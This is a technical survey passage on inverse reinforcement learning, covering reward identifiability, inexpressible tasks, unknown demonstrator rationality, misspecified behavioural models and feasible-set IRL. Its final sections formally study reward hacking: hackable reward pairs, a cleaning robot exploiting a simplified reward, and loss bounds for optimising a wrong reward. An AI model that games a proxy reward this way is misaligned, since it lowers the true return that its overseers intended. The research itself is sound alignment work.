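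They tested this on a five-by-five grid with 15 steps. The reward was identifiable in the open grid but not after they removed the transitions that leave the agent where it is, because the agent then alternates between two sets of squares, like the black and white squares of a chessboard. The reward also became unidentifiable when they added a barrier around some squares. If the agent started inside, the rewards there could change without affecting its policy.

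### Weighted features

Observers often assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s,a) = θ·φ(s,a), with only the weights θ unknown. The possible rewards then form a subspace, and the feasible set includes only rewards in that subspace.

A linear programme can test whether a target policy μ is still possible. Let ψ(s,a) be the expected discounted total of each feature for an agent that takes a in s and follows μ afterwards. Then Q(s,a) = θ·ψ(s,a), and the programme maximises ε subject to

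θ·( ψ(s,μ(s)) − ψ(s,a) ) ≥ ε for every state s and every action a other than μ(s),

with each weight between −1 and 1. If the largest ε is positive, some choice of weights makes μ uniquely optimal. The test for cheap attacks on linear MDPs works in a similar way, but also fixes the rewards for the target's own actions.

In the two rooms, suppose the agent receives b for each step it begins in B and pays c each time it moves. The table gives the conditions under which each deterministic policy is uniquely optimal:

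| Target policy | Without a moving cost (c = 0) | With a moving cost c |
|---|---|---|
| Go to B and stay | b > 0 | c between −b/3 and b, with b > 0 |
| Go to A and stay | b < 0 | c between b/3 and −b, with b < 0 |
| Stay in both rooms | never | c above both b and −b |
| Move at every step | never | c below both b/3 and −b/3 |

One extra feature makes all four policies possible again. For the target of staying in both rooms, the two constraints are c − b ≥ ε and c + b ≥ ε, so the best choice is b = 0 and c = 1, with ε = 1. The extra feature also brings back the uncertainty about what the demonstrator that stays in B would do in A. With b = 1, it would leave A if c = 0.5 and stay there if c = 1.5. An observer who knows that moving is never rewarded, so that c ≥ 0, can rule out constant moving as a target.

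With a noisy demonstrator, restricting the reward to a weighted sum of features can make it fully identifiable. Shehab and colleagues placed two landmarks, a burger joint and a charging station, in one of the grids where the reward had been unidentifiable. They assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of the agent's distances to the two. In all four arrangements they tried, the agent's policy determined the reward at least up to a constant, and in three it determined the constant too. An added constant can go undetected only if some combination of the features is constant. This happens, for example, if the landmarks are in opposite corners, because the two distances then always add up to the same number. Rolland and colleagues used the same condition on the features to identify the reward exactly in their investment model.

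### Tasks that no reward can express

Even the widest class considered so far, the reward functions R(s,a,s′), can't express every task, because these functions are Markov, meaning that they can't depend on what happened earlier. They can still express a single deterministic target policy, but *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) shows that they can't express some sets of acceptable policies and some rankings of policies.

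Suppose someone wants the agent to do the same thing in both rooms, so that "always stay" and "always move" are acceptable and the other two deterministic policies are not. If both acceptable policies are optimal, staying and moving must both be optimal in each room. Then moving out of A and staying in B is also optimal, even though it isn't acceptable. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the general rule that a set of policies is the full set of optimal policies for some reward exactly when it consists of all the policies that choose from a fixed list of permitted actions in each state. So no reward makes a random strategy, such as playing rock, paper and scissors equally often, uniquely optimal.

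Abel and colleagues also give a test that works from occupancy measures. If the agent starts in each room half the time, these are:

| Policy | A, stay | A, move | B, stay | B, move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Always move | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Go to B and stay | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Go to A and stay | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The test takes the acceptable policies and every policy that differs from one of them in a single state. It requires the acceptable policies to have equal returns and the others to return at least ε less, then finds the largest ε by linear programming. Here the two unacceptable rows add up to 1.5 times the first row plus 0.5 times the second. If the acceptable policies both return J, the unacceptable ones must return J on average, so they can't both return less than J. The largest ε is therefore zero, and no reward expresses the task. The same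 sum rules out any ranking that places "always stay" and "always move" above both of the others.

Letting the acceptable policies have slightly different returns sometimes helps, as long as they all have higher returns than the unacceptable ones. This doesn't work for the task above, but it does if "always move" is the only unacceptable policy. A reward of −1 for each move gives that policy a return of −2, while the others have returns of 0 or −0.5.

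Abel and colleagues applied the test to random sets of policies, 200 for each setting, in small environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and this happened more often when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. The test runs in polynomial time, but only if rewards can take any value. Abel and colleagues prove that a version of the problem that allows only finitely many reward values is NP-hard.

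They measure success by the return from the starting state, so they also count a task as inexpressible when an acceptable policy and an unacceptable one differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. Such cases are a weaker objection to rewards. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) defines preferences between policies by their outcomes, and on that definition nobody can prefer one of two policies with identical outcomes.

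Doing the same thing in both rooms is a sensible task, but it needs a richer reward. If the state also recorded the agent's previous action, a penalty for changing actions would be enough. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proves that rewards with several components can characterise any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases.

### When the true reward is outside the class

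A narrow class can give a unique answer, but if the true reward lies outside it, that answer is wrong or there is no answer at all. Having no answer is often better, because it reveals the mistake. For state-only rewards and an MCE demonstrator, Cao and colleagues give an exact test. Choose any action a₀ for comparison. Some state-only reward fits exactly when there is a function v of the state such that

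α log( π(a|s) / π(a₀|s) ) = γ ( E[v(s′) | s,a] − E[v(s′) | s,a₀] ) for all s and a.

In the two rooms, the demonstrator must therefore leave A as often as it stays in B. A demonstrator with the true reward and α = 1 does both 62% of the time, so it passes. The demonstrator that stays 90% of the time in both rooms fails, because it leaves A only 10% of the time. The log odds of moving in the two rooms should sum to zero, but they sum to −4.4. With 100 visits to each room, the standard error of this sum is about 0.47, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

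When the test fails, Cao and colleagues suggest choosing the v that comes closest to solving the equations, which limits how much the resulting reward depends on the action. For the demonstrator that stays 90% of the time, this gives equal values to both rooms and a penalty of 2.2 for moving. This reward fits the behaviour perfectly but is wrong if the demonstrator prefers B.

Failing to find a reward can also show where an assumption stops holding. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* allows the reward to change during an episode and finds an explanation with the fewest changes. Its algorithm works backwards from the end of the episode for as long as one fixed reward explains the demonstrator's policy. When no fixed reward fits, it records a change and starts again from there. The paper proves that no other explanation has fewer changes.

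However, the observer can't tell from a failed fit whether the reward class, the discount factor or the behavioural model is wrong. For example, a demonstrator might stay 90% of the time out of habit, even though its reward depends only on the room.

Some restrictions are consistent with anything the demonstrator does. In econometrics, a common one is to choose an "anchor" action in every state and assume that its reward is known. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) develops an estimation method for this and similar assumptions. An anchor fixes the one number per state that an MCE demonstrator's policy leaves free, so there is always exactly one reward that fits. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes such a constraint as a way to pick one representative from all the rewards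 that explain the same behaviour. If the observer assumes that staying is worth 0 in both rooms, the answer is again a cost of 2.2 for moving and no preference between the rooms.

A restriction that could fail to fit the data may still fit perfectly when it's false. Suppose the demonstrator prefers B by 1 per step, with penalties of 3.2 for leaving A and 1.2 for leaving B. It then stays 90% of the time in both rooms. An observer who assumes that the penalty for moving is the same in both rooms finds a perfect fit at b = 0 and c = 2.2, and concludes that the demonstrator doesn't care which room it is in. More data from the same rooms would only make the observer more confident. Locking the door would expose the error because it distinguishes the two rewards.

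False restrictions are even harder to detect when the demonstrator is optimal and stays in B. Every state-only reward that fits this behavior makes leaving A optimal. If the true reward is the earlier one that gives 10 for staying in A and −9 for leaving B, a state-only reward still fits just as well, but a learner that optimizes it will leave A when it should stay.

The observer's summary of the data can also hide a failure. Suppose a demonstrator decides at the start of each episode whether to stay or to move throughout. If it chooses each option half the time and starts in each room equally often, it stays on half of its visits to either room, and a constant reward fits these frequencies perfectly. A learner with that reward may move to B and then stay there, which the demonstrator never does. The observer could discover this by looking at whole trajectories, since none of them mixes the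 two actions.

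## When the demonstrator's rationality is unknown

A demonstrator that stays in its room 90% of the time may dislike moving, or it may stay out of habit. The two explanations lead to different rewards, and so far the observer has chosen between them by assuming a behavioural model. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption and treat both the demonstrator's reward and its way of making decisions as unknown.

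### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

They call this second unknown the planner, a function p that turns any reward R into a policy p(R) and includes all the demonstrator's biases and mistakes. The observer knows the demonstrator's entire policy π and looks for a pair (p, R) with p(R) = π.

Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. For a policy π, the planner p with p(R) = π for every reward R does this, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward. Someone who wants to make a target policy optimal can use any reward that does so, and no demonstrations will rule it out.

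The planner in this proof is indifferent to its reward, but planners that do respond to the reward cause the same problem. In the two rooms, each of the following pairs predicts that the demonstrator moves to B and stays there:

| Planner | Reward | What a learner that optimises this reward does |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises return | 1 per step in B | Goes to B and stays |
| Ignores its reward | 0 everywhere | Anything |
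| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for leaving A or staying in B, 0 otherwise | Goes to B and stays |
| Minimises return | −1 per step in B | Goes to A and stays |

The third row uses what Armstrong and Mindermann call the greedy planner. Its reward is 1 whenever the action matches the demonstrator's, so a learner that optimises it will copy the demonstrator, mistakes included. In the last row, the demonstrator is a perfect anti-optimiser that minimises the negative of the true reward. A learner that optimises this negative reward ends up in A and gets the lowest possible true reward.

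Locking the door or changing the discount factor could distinguish rewards when the observer knew the behavioural model. These experiments don't help when the demonstrator's rationality is unknown, because minimising −R produces the same behaviour as maximising R in every environment.

Averaging over planners doesn't help either, unless some planners are more plausible than others. Suppose the only candidate rewards are the true reward and its negative, and the demonstrator follows one of the four deterministic policies. There are 4 × 4 = 16 planners, since each assigns one of four policies to each of the two rewards. Four of them assign the observed policy to the true reward, and four assign it to the negative. An observer who considers all 16 equally likely therefore learns nothing about the reward from the demonstrator's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of Hume's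 argument that what ought to be doesn't follow from what is.

### What a learner risks

A learner that can't rule out any reward can't guarantee low regret by choosing a cautious policy. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2017 result by Everitt and co-workers showing that every policy has some reward under which its regret is at least half the maximum possible across all policies and rewards.

One way to see this is to compare a reward with its negative. Let V_R^π be the return of π under R. The regret of π under R is max V_R − V_R^π. Under −R, the best policy is the one that was worst under R, so the regret of π is V_R^π − min V_R. The sum is

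Reg(π,R) + Reg(π,−R) = max V_R − min V_R,

which doesn't depend on π. At least one of the two regrets must be half of this sum or more. Choosing the R with the widest range of returns gives the result.

If rewards in the two rooms can be anything between −1 and 1, returns lie between −2 and 2. With a reward of 1 for moving and −1 for staying, returns span this whole range. Every policy therefore risks a regret of at least 2, half the worst possible regret of 4.

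### Why a preference for simplicity doesn't help

Observers can usually escape results of this kind by preferring simpler hypotheses, as Occam's razor recommends. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. They argue that this doesn't single out the true pair:

1. A program that outputs a compatible pair needs little extra code to output the policy, because it only has to apply p to R. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy.
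2. A program that outputs the policy needs little extra code to output the indifferent or the greedy pair. These pairs are therefore about as simple as any compatible pair can be.
3. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner reverse it back also takes little code. The reversed pair is therefore about as simple as the original.

This holds even if the shortest explanation of the behaviour is "it likes B and plans well", because the greedy pair can contain that explanation as a subroutine. Its reward function computes what a good planner who likes B would do and returns 1 if the action matches.

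How much extra code the conversions above need depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the true pair and every other pair takes a very long program. Switching languages changes complexities by at most a constant, but this constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the theorem to "reasonable" languages, in which the conversions add at most c to the length of a program, for some c that seems intuitively low. Most of the result is thus built into the definition of a reasonable language. Ordinary programming languages fit this definition, since finding the action with the highest reward takes only a short loop.

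The size of c also matters more than "about as simple" suggests. A standard simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for each additional bit, so a difference of ten bits changes the odds by a factor of about 1,000. Even if the argument holds, a simplicity prior could therefore strongly favour either the true pair or its reversal. But that preference would have little to do with the demonstrator. For example, a language with a built-in command for finding a maximum, but none for finding a minimum, would favour the maximiser because the maximiser's program is shorter.

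Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a pair people would consider reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones, so that a simplicity prior would actively favour the wrong answer. They support this with examples instead of a proof:

- A reasonable planner has to specify the size of each bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and this effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.
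- People disagree about what is rational. American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people who heard an argument about a well-known decision puzzle sometimes changed their minds about the rational answer.
- Nobody has found a simple procedure that extracts preferences from behaviour, despite a long search.

The disagreements are good evidence that behaviour doesn't determine how to divide it into a planner and a reward. The failed search is weaker evidence, because a short program can be hard to find. The conjecture isn't essential, though, because even if the reasonable pair were exactly as simple as the degenerate ones, simplicity would give the observer no reason to choose it.

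Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time as well as program length might penalise the greedy pair, which has to compute the policy once for every action it considers, but not the indifferent pair, which runs as fast as the policy. Limiting the complexity of only the reward or only the planner fails because each degenerate pair has one very simple part. Requiring the two parts to be equally complex would exclude these pairs, but not mixtures that use the indifferent planner in some states and the greedy one in others.

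### Assumptions that behaviour can't supply

People do infer each other's preferences, and their inferences often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as approximately rational. They call these assumptions normative because observation alone can't justify them. They hope that a few such assumptions would let an observer infer the rest from data.

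An observer could try to infer the demonstrator's reward by examining how it reaches its decisions. In one example, Alice holds a strong poker hand that Bob can beat only with an unlikely pair of cards, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win money and believe, based on the cards, that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, based on his confidence, that his hand is better. The two rewards are exact opposites. If Alice were a computer program, the observer could check whether her code estimates Bob's hand from the cards or from his behaviour. But the observer would have to assume that the program's variables mean what their names suggest, and a human brain has no variable names.

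The observer could also learn the planner from data. If it knows what the demonstrator wants in some tasks, it can see how the demonstrator turns rewards into actions there and apply the same planner to other tasks. A single task with a known reward is enough to distinguish a maximiser from a minimiser. The method assumes that the observer is right about the known rewards and that the planner stays the same from task to task. Armstrong and Mindermann consider it promising to start from a noisily rational planner and adapt it to fit a systematically irrational agent. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah and co-workers learned the behavioural model and the reward in two separate steps in 2019 and found that this approach has significant practical challenges.

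The observer can also allow only a few planners. Evans and co-workers, for example, infer preferences together with specific biases, such as short-sighted planning. This rules out indifferent planners and anti-optimisers, but even a small set can leave too much freedom. Suppose the demonstrator in the two rooms either plans perfectly or looks only one step ahead. It moves to B and stays there. The table gives rewards under which a demonstrator that looks one step ahead would do this, together with the policy that each makes optimal for a learner that plans properly:

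| Learner's optimal policy | A, stay | A, move | B, stay | B, move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to B and stay | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Move at every step | 0 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Stay in both rooms | 1 | 1.1 | 0 | −2 |
| Go to A and stay | 1 | 1.1 | 0 | −0.5 |

Adding one plausible bias to the list of planners makes every deterministic policy a possible target, even though the observer has seen the demonstrator act in both rooms. In the last row, the demonstrator leaves A to get a reward of 1.1 instead of 1 and doesn't notice that leaving loses it 1 per step from then on.

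How one splits behaviour into a planner and a reward also determines what counts as manipulation. If someone buys a product after seeing an advertisement, either they want the product or the advertisement has made them act against their preferences. Both explanations can fit everything the person does, with and without the advertisement. Under the second, the advertiser has overridden the person's reward, by which Armstrong and Mindermann mean putting someone in a situation where their behaviour leads to high regret. But a learner that knew an irrational person's reward exactly could raise that person's return by overriding their decisions and making them act rationally. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their framework doesn't yet include the value of deciding for oneself.

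### When the model is only slightly wrong

Observers usually have a behavioural model that is roughly right. Skalse and Abate ask which errors in the model are harmless. The observer picks a reward that would produce the observed policy under the assumed model, but the true reward produced that policy under a different model. Depending on the standard used, the error is harmless if the two rewards always have the same optimal policies or if they always rank all policies in the same order.

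If the observer knows the transition probabilities and the discount factor, the conditions are:

| Assumed model | Optimal policies are correct if the demonstrator | Ranking of all policies is correct if the demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | follows exactly this model | no guarantee, even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann-rational | takes every action sometimes and the optimal ones most often | is Boltzmann-rational with any β |
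| MCE | acts like an MCE agent whose reward has the same optimal policies as the true one | is an MCE agent with any α |

A wrong β, like a wrong α, only rescales the inferred reward. This holds even if the true β varies with the demonstrator's reward, as it would if people concentrated harder when more was at stake.

The Boltzmann model tolerates many other errors if the observer only needs an optimal policy. Suppose a demonstrator has the earlier reward for sitting still and chooses the wrong action 10% of the time, however much the mistake lowers its return. A mistake lowers the return by 0.25 in room A and by 1.5 in room B, but an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 infers a loss of 2.2 in both rooms. The inferred reward has the right optimal policy, which is to move to B and stay there. But for an agent that starts in A, it ranks always moving above always staying,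 which reverses the true ranking.

The MCE model isn't robust to Boltzmann-rational behaviour, even though the two models look similar. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 and γ = 0.5 chooses between two rooms. One has a single action with a reward of 1 per step, and the other has ten interchangeable actions with a reward of 2 per step. The demonstrator picks the second room 73% of the time. An observer who assumes the MCE model with α = 1 expects the demonstrator to favour the second room much more strongly just because it has more actions, and so infers that it is worth 2.6 less than the first. A learner that optimises the inferred reward will choose the wrong room.

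These conditions assume that the observer knows the policy exactly. Small errors in the observed policy can also reverse the result. Suppose the true reward in B were 0.01 per step instead of 1. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 would then leave A 50.12% of the time. Under the negative of this reward, it would leave 49.88% of the time, so an error of 0.24 percentage points could make one reward look like the other. Skalse and Abate prove that every continuous behavioural model has this problem. Requiring rewards to have a minimum size doesn't solve it, because shaping can make rewards arbitrarily large without changing how much a mistake reduces the return.

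### Wrong discount factors and transition probabilities

The most damaging errors are in the assumed discount factor and transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, for rewards that rank all policies identically, to 1, for a reward and its negative. They prove that under all three standard models, even the slightest error in either assumption makes it impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5. The only exception is for discount factors in environments where actions don't affect what happens next.

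In the two rooms, suppose a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 discounts at 0.5, but the observer believes the discount factor is 0.49. Under that belief, this reward fits the demonstrations perfectly: 50.5 for staying in A, 100 for leaving A, 0 for staying in B and −49.5 for leaving B. With a discount factor of 0.49, a mistake in either room lowers the return by 0.5, as the demonstrator's behaviour implies. With the correct factor, staying in A forever returns 101, while moving to B and staying there returns 100. From B, it is best to leave and then stay in A, so in both rooms the learner does the opposite of what the demonstrator prefers.

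This happens because the shaping in this reward cancels only at a discount factor of 0.49. If the learner also planned with 0.49, it would go to B. The theorem doesn't cover this mismatch, because it compares the true and inferred rewards under a single discount factor.

A wrong belief about the transition probabilities can cause the same problem as a change of environment. Suppose the observer believes that the door out of A jams on 1% of attempts, when it always works. Rewards of −2 for getting through and 198 for a jam then fit an optimal demonstrator's behaviour, by S′-redistribution. But a learner that optimises these rewards in the real environment stays in A.

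A limit on the size of rewards would protect against small errors, as it would against small changes in the environment, provided that the true reward is within the limit. In the two rooms, an error of 0.01 in the discount factor can change the learner's policy only if the highest and lowest rewards differ by at least 75.

Restricting the form of the reward can help too. If the observer assumes that the reward depends only on the room, then with the same error in the discount factor they infer a difference of 1.02 between B and A instead of 1. In this case, a wrong discount factor has the same effect as a wrong β. Skalse and Abate say that such restrictions can avoid some of their negative results, but only if both the true and the learned reward satisfy the restrictions. They also note that in experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan, wrong behavioural models led to large errors in the reward,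 which shrank as the models improved. The theorems concern the worst reward that fits, which an algorithm won't necessarily choose.

### Several imperfect demonstrators

An observer may know roughly how good a demonstrator is without knowing how it makes decisions. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, the observer specifies an upper bound ε_k on how far each demonstrator k falls short of the best possible return, and the method keeps only the rewards in every demonstrator's feasible set.

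A linear programme can search this set. Let d_k be the demonstrator's occupancy measure multiplied by 1 − γ, so that it sums to 1. A non-negative reward r that sums to 1 is feasible if there is a function v of the state such that

v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ E[v(s′)] for all s and a,

(1 − γ) E[v(s₀)] − r·d_k ≤ ε_k for every demonstrator k.

The first condition ensures that v is at least as high as the optimal value function, and the second limits each demonstrator's shortfall.

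Suppose a demonstrator in the two rooms takes the right action 80% of the time and starts in each room equally often. The true reward, rescaled to sum to 1, is 0.5 for either action in B. The demonstrator falls short of the best return by 0.05 under this reward and by 0.2 under the opposite reward, which is 0.5 for either action in A. A declared limit of 0.1 on this shortfall keeps the true reward and excludes its opposite. A limit of 0.2 or more keeps both, and a limit below 0.05 excludes both.

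More demonstrators don't always help identify the reward. For example, a demonstrator that always stays and one that always moves each fall short of optimal by 0.125 under both the true reward and its opposite, so no limits on their shortfalls can keep one reward and exclude the other.

The paper measures success by how far a truly optimal policy could fall short under any reward still in the set. Its first guarantee covers demonstrators that are close to optimal. If some weighted average of their occupancy measures is within distance D of the optimal policy's occupancy measure, and the average of their limits with the same weights is ε, the shortfall is at most D + ε. For the demonstrator that is right 80% of the time, this bound is 0.51, which is weak when returns lie between 0 and 1.

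The second guarantee doesn't require any demonstrator to be nearly optimal. Let d* be the optimal policy's occupancy measure, and let r be a reward under which that policy falls short by more than δ. The guarantee requires a demonstrator k and a second reward r′, under which the optimal policy really is optimal, with two properties. Demonstrator k must come within δ of its limit under r′, and changing the reward from r′ to r must increase the optimal policy's lead over k. The shortfall of k under r is then

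(shortfall of d* under r) + (r − r′)·(d* − d_k) + (shortfall of k under r′).

The first term is more than δ, the second is positive, and the third is at least ε_k − δ, so the total exceeds ε_k and r is not in the feasible set. If every such r has a matching demonstrator, no remaining reward makes the optimal policy fall short by more than δ. A finite number of demonstrators can be enough. However, the condition refers to the optimal policy, so an observer who has seen only imperfect behaviour can't check it.

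The paper compares this approach with an MCE method that fits one reward to all the demonstrations, using a fixed noise level for each demonstrator. Suppose one demonstrator nearly always chooses the better of two actions and has a low limit, while many others always choose the worse action and have a limit of 1. A limit of 1 excludes nothing, so those demonstrators have no effect on the feasible set. If there are enough of these demonstrators, the MCE method will fit a reward that favors the worse action, because it treats every choice as evidence that the chosen action is good.

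The experiments used a grid of 400 squares with 20 portals, some of which lead to shortcuts. In one case, the first demonstrator knew how to use one portal, the second knew two, and so on. In the other, each demonstrator knew a different portal. The table shows how far the optimal policy fell short under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps:

| Demonstrators | Method | One demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
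|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly skilled | MCE | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | MCE | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second case is the better test, because in the first the twentieth demonstrator is optimal. A weakness of the score is that a constant reward would get a perfect 0, since every policy is optimal under it. The method avoids constant rewards by choosing the feasible reward that most favours the demonstrators over a worse baseline policy, but the score doesn't measure how well a learner trained on that reward would do.

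A second experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on arithmetic problems that require up to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five demonstrators could use only one tool correctly. The experiment measured how often the trained model scored a perfect answer above an answer with at most one wrong call. With the feasible-set method, this rate rose from 64% with one demonstrator to 75% with all five. The MCE method averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

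This approach requires someone to supply the limits. A limit that is too low can exclude the true reward, and the second guarantee also requires nearly exact limits. In the grid, the researchers set every limit to 0.1, even when the demonstrators' skills differed. The paper suggests starting with loose limits when the right ones are unknown, then tightening them while monitoring performance on separate data.

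Comparisons between demonstrators can supply some of the missing information. Knowing that one demonstrator outperforms another by at least a certain amount adds a linear constraint that excludes constant rewards. But the observer can't get the limits or the comparisons from the demonstrations alone. For example, a demonstrator that goes to B and stays there has a shortfall of zero if it likes B and the largest possible shortfall if it likes A.

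## How much is lost by optimising a consistent but wrong reward

An observer doesn't always need to know which of several rewards is the true one. For example, the reward of 0.6 for staying in A fits the behaviour of a demonstrator that starts in B, and it misleads only a learner that starts in A.

### When ambiguity is harmless

Skalse and colleagues compare what the data determine with what a particular use requires. Let f(R) be the data that would result if R were the true reward, and let g(R) be what the user wants to compute from the reward, such as its optimal policies. The ambiguity is harmless if

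f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂) for all rewards R₁ and R₂.

For an optimal demonstrator that starts in B, f(R) is the optimal behaviour from B. If the user wants the best behaviour from B, f and g are the same function, so the condition holds. If the user wants the best behaviour from A, the condition fails, because the true reward and the 0.6 reward have the same f but different g. If f(R) is instead the whole policy of a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, the condition holds when the user wants optimal policies in the same environment, but not when the user wants them in an environment with different transition probabilities.

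Choosing the optimal policies as g assumes that the learner will find one of them, but training often stops before it does. The reward for sitting still shares its optimal policy with the true reward, but a learner optimising it could switch from always moving to always staying, which would lower its true return.

### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a definition that covers such cases. Two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

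J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

so that switching from π to π′ raises the return under one reward and lowers it under the other. If there are no such policies, the rewards are unhackable. An unhackable pair may still disagree about ties. In particular, a trivial reward, which gives every policy the same return, is unhackable with any other.

The table shows the returns of four policies for an agent that starts in A. Each of the last three columns changes one number in the true reward.

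| Policy | True reward | 0.6 for staying in A | 0.5 for leaving B | 0 for leaving B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Always move | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Go to B and stay | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leave A with probability 1/3 per step, then stay in B | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The true reward and the 0.6 reward are a hackable pair because they differ on whether it is better to stay in A or go to B. The reward of 0.5 for leaving B is also hackable with the true reward, even though both rank the three deterministic policies in the same order. It ranks always moving below the policy in the last row, while the true reward ranks always moving above that policy.

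This always happens. If an agent can follow any stochastic policy, two non-trivial rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically. The reason is that return is linear in the occupancy measure:

1. Suppose two non-trivial rewards are unhackable. Some policy must then be best under both. Otherwise, the best policy under each reward would do worse under the other, and these two policies would make the pair hackable. For the same reason, some policy must be worst under both.
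2. Let an agent toss a biased coin at the start, then follow the best policy with probability λ and the worst policy otherwise. By linearity, its return rises in a straight line with λ under both rewards.
3. Any other policy π has the same return as this mixture at some λ = α under the first reward, and at some λ = β under the second. If α and β differed, the mixture halfway between them would be better than π under one reward and worse under the other. So α and β must be equal for every policy, and both rewards rank policies by this number.

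In the table, always moving matches the mixture at 2/3 under the true reward and at 1/3 under the reward of 0.5 for leaving B. The policy in the last row has the same occupancy measure as the mixture at 1/2.

The coin toss requires the agent to remember the result, which it can't do if its policy depends only on the current state, so Skalse, Howe and colleagues prove the theorem for such policies in another way. Their proof applies to any set that contains some policy and all policies with slightly different action probabilities. The set of all nearly optimal policies is one example, and the set of all nearly deterministic policies is another. Training the learner well enough to avoid bad policies therefore doesn't make more rewards unhackable.

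A non-trivial reward that is unhackable with the true reward differs from it only by shaping, positive scaling and S′-redistribution. If the behavioural model is right, every reward consistent with an MCE demonstrator's whole policy meets this condition in the same environment. A reward consistent with an optimal demonstrator's policy may not meet it.

### Finite sets of policies

If the agent can choose only from a finite set of policies, such as the deterministic ones, other unhackable rewards always exist, provided that at least two policies in the set have different occupancy measures. If we change the true reward gradually until it reverses the order of two policies, they must tie on the way. The reward at that point is unhackable because it disagrees with the true one only about ties. In the table, a reward of 0 for leaving B makes always moving tie with always staying. This reward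 and the true one never rank two deterministic policies in opposite orders, although the last row shows that they are hackable over stochastic policies.

A reward of this kind, which adds ties but keeps all existing ones, is a simplification of the true reward. Let D be the number of independent directions in which the policies' occupancy measures differ, and let d be the number of directions needed to describe the differences between policies already tied under the true reward. A non-trivial simplification exists exactly when d ≤ D − 2.

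Skalse, Howe and colleagues use an environment with the same layout as the two rooms, where the agent is equally likely to start in either room. There are 24 ways to rank the four deterministic policies without ties, and 12 of them correspond to some reward. D is 2, so a new tie can be added only if no policies tie already. Under the true reward, always staying and always moving both have a return of 1, so d is 1 and no simplification exists.

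Simplifying a reward by intuition can therefore go wrong. One of their examples is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. Rewarding it for only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but rewarding it for only the attic is hackable, because the robot would then prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning both other rooms. Similarly, a reward of 1 per room is unhackable if the rooms' true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, but hackable if the kitchen is worth 3, because the robot would prefer cleaning the attic and bedroom to cleaning the kitchen, which is worth more than both together.

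The definition is strict because it counts every disagreement, including those that no learner would exploit. A policy with a low return under the learned reward and a high true return makes the pair hackable, but a learner is unlikely to find it. The paper's example is an agent learning to wash dishes, which probably won't solve climate change along the way. The theorem therefore shows only that training on a learned reward can lower the true return. The paper recommends training a policy on learned rewards in a controlled setting and testing it before deployment.

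### Measuring the difference between two rewards

Comparing two rewards number by number can give a misleading estimate of the loss. The 0.6 reward is at a Euclidean distance of 0.6 from the true reward. The arrival reward is farther away, at a distance of 1.4, yet it ranks all policies correctly.

The distance from 0 to 1 that Skalse and Abate use to compare rewards avoids this problem. It belongs to a family called STARC metrics. One version, for rewards written as R(s,a), works as follows:

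1. Remove the part of each reward that is shaping, by projecting the reward onto the directions at right angles to all shaping changes.
2. Rescale what is left to length 1.
3. Take half the Euclidean distance between the results.

The distance between the true reward and the arrival reward is now 0. Between the true reward and the 0.6 reward it is 0.65.

This distance d limits the loss. Suppose a learner switches from π to π̃ because the learned reward ranks π̃ at least as high. Let Δ be the occupancy measure of π minus that of π̃, and let c be the length of the true reward after the first step. Then

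J(π) − J(π̃) ≤ 2 d c ‖Δ‖.

To see why, let r and r̃ be the true and learned rewards after rescaling. The learner's preference means that r̃·Δ ≤ 0, so r·Δ ≤ (r − r̃)·Δ, which is at most ‖r − r̃‖‖Δ‖, or 2d‖Δ‖. The true loss is c times r·Δ, so it is at most 2cd‖Δ‖. For a learner in A that stays there instead of going to B, c is 0.45 and ‖Δ‖ is 2.45, so the bound is 1.43, while the actual loss is 1.

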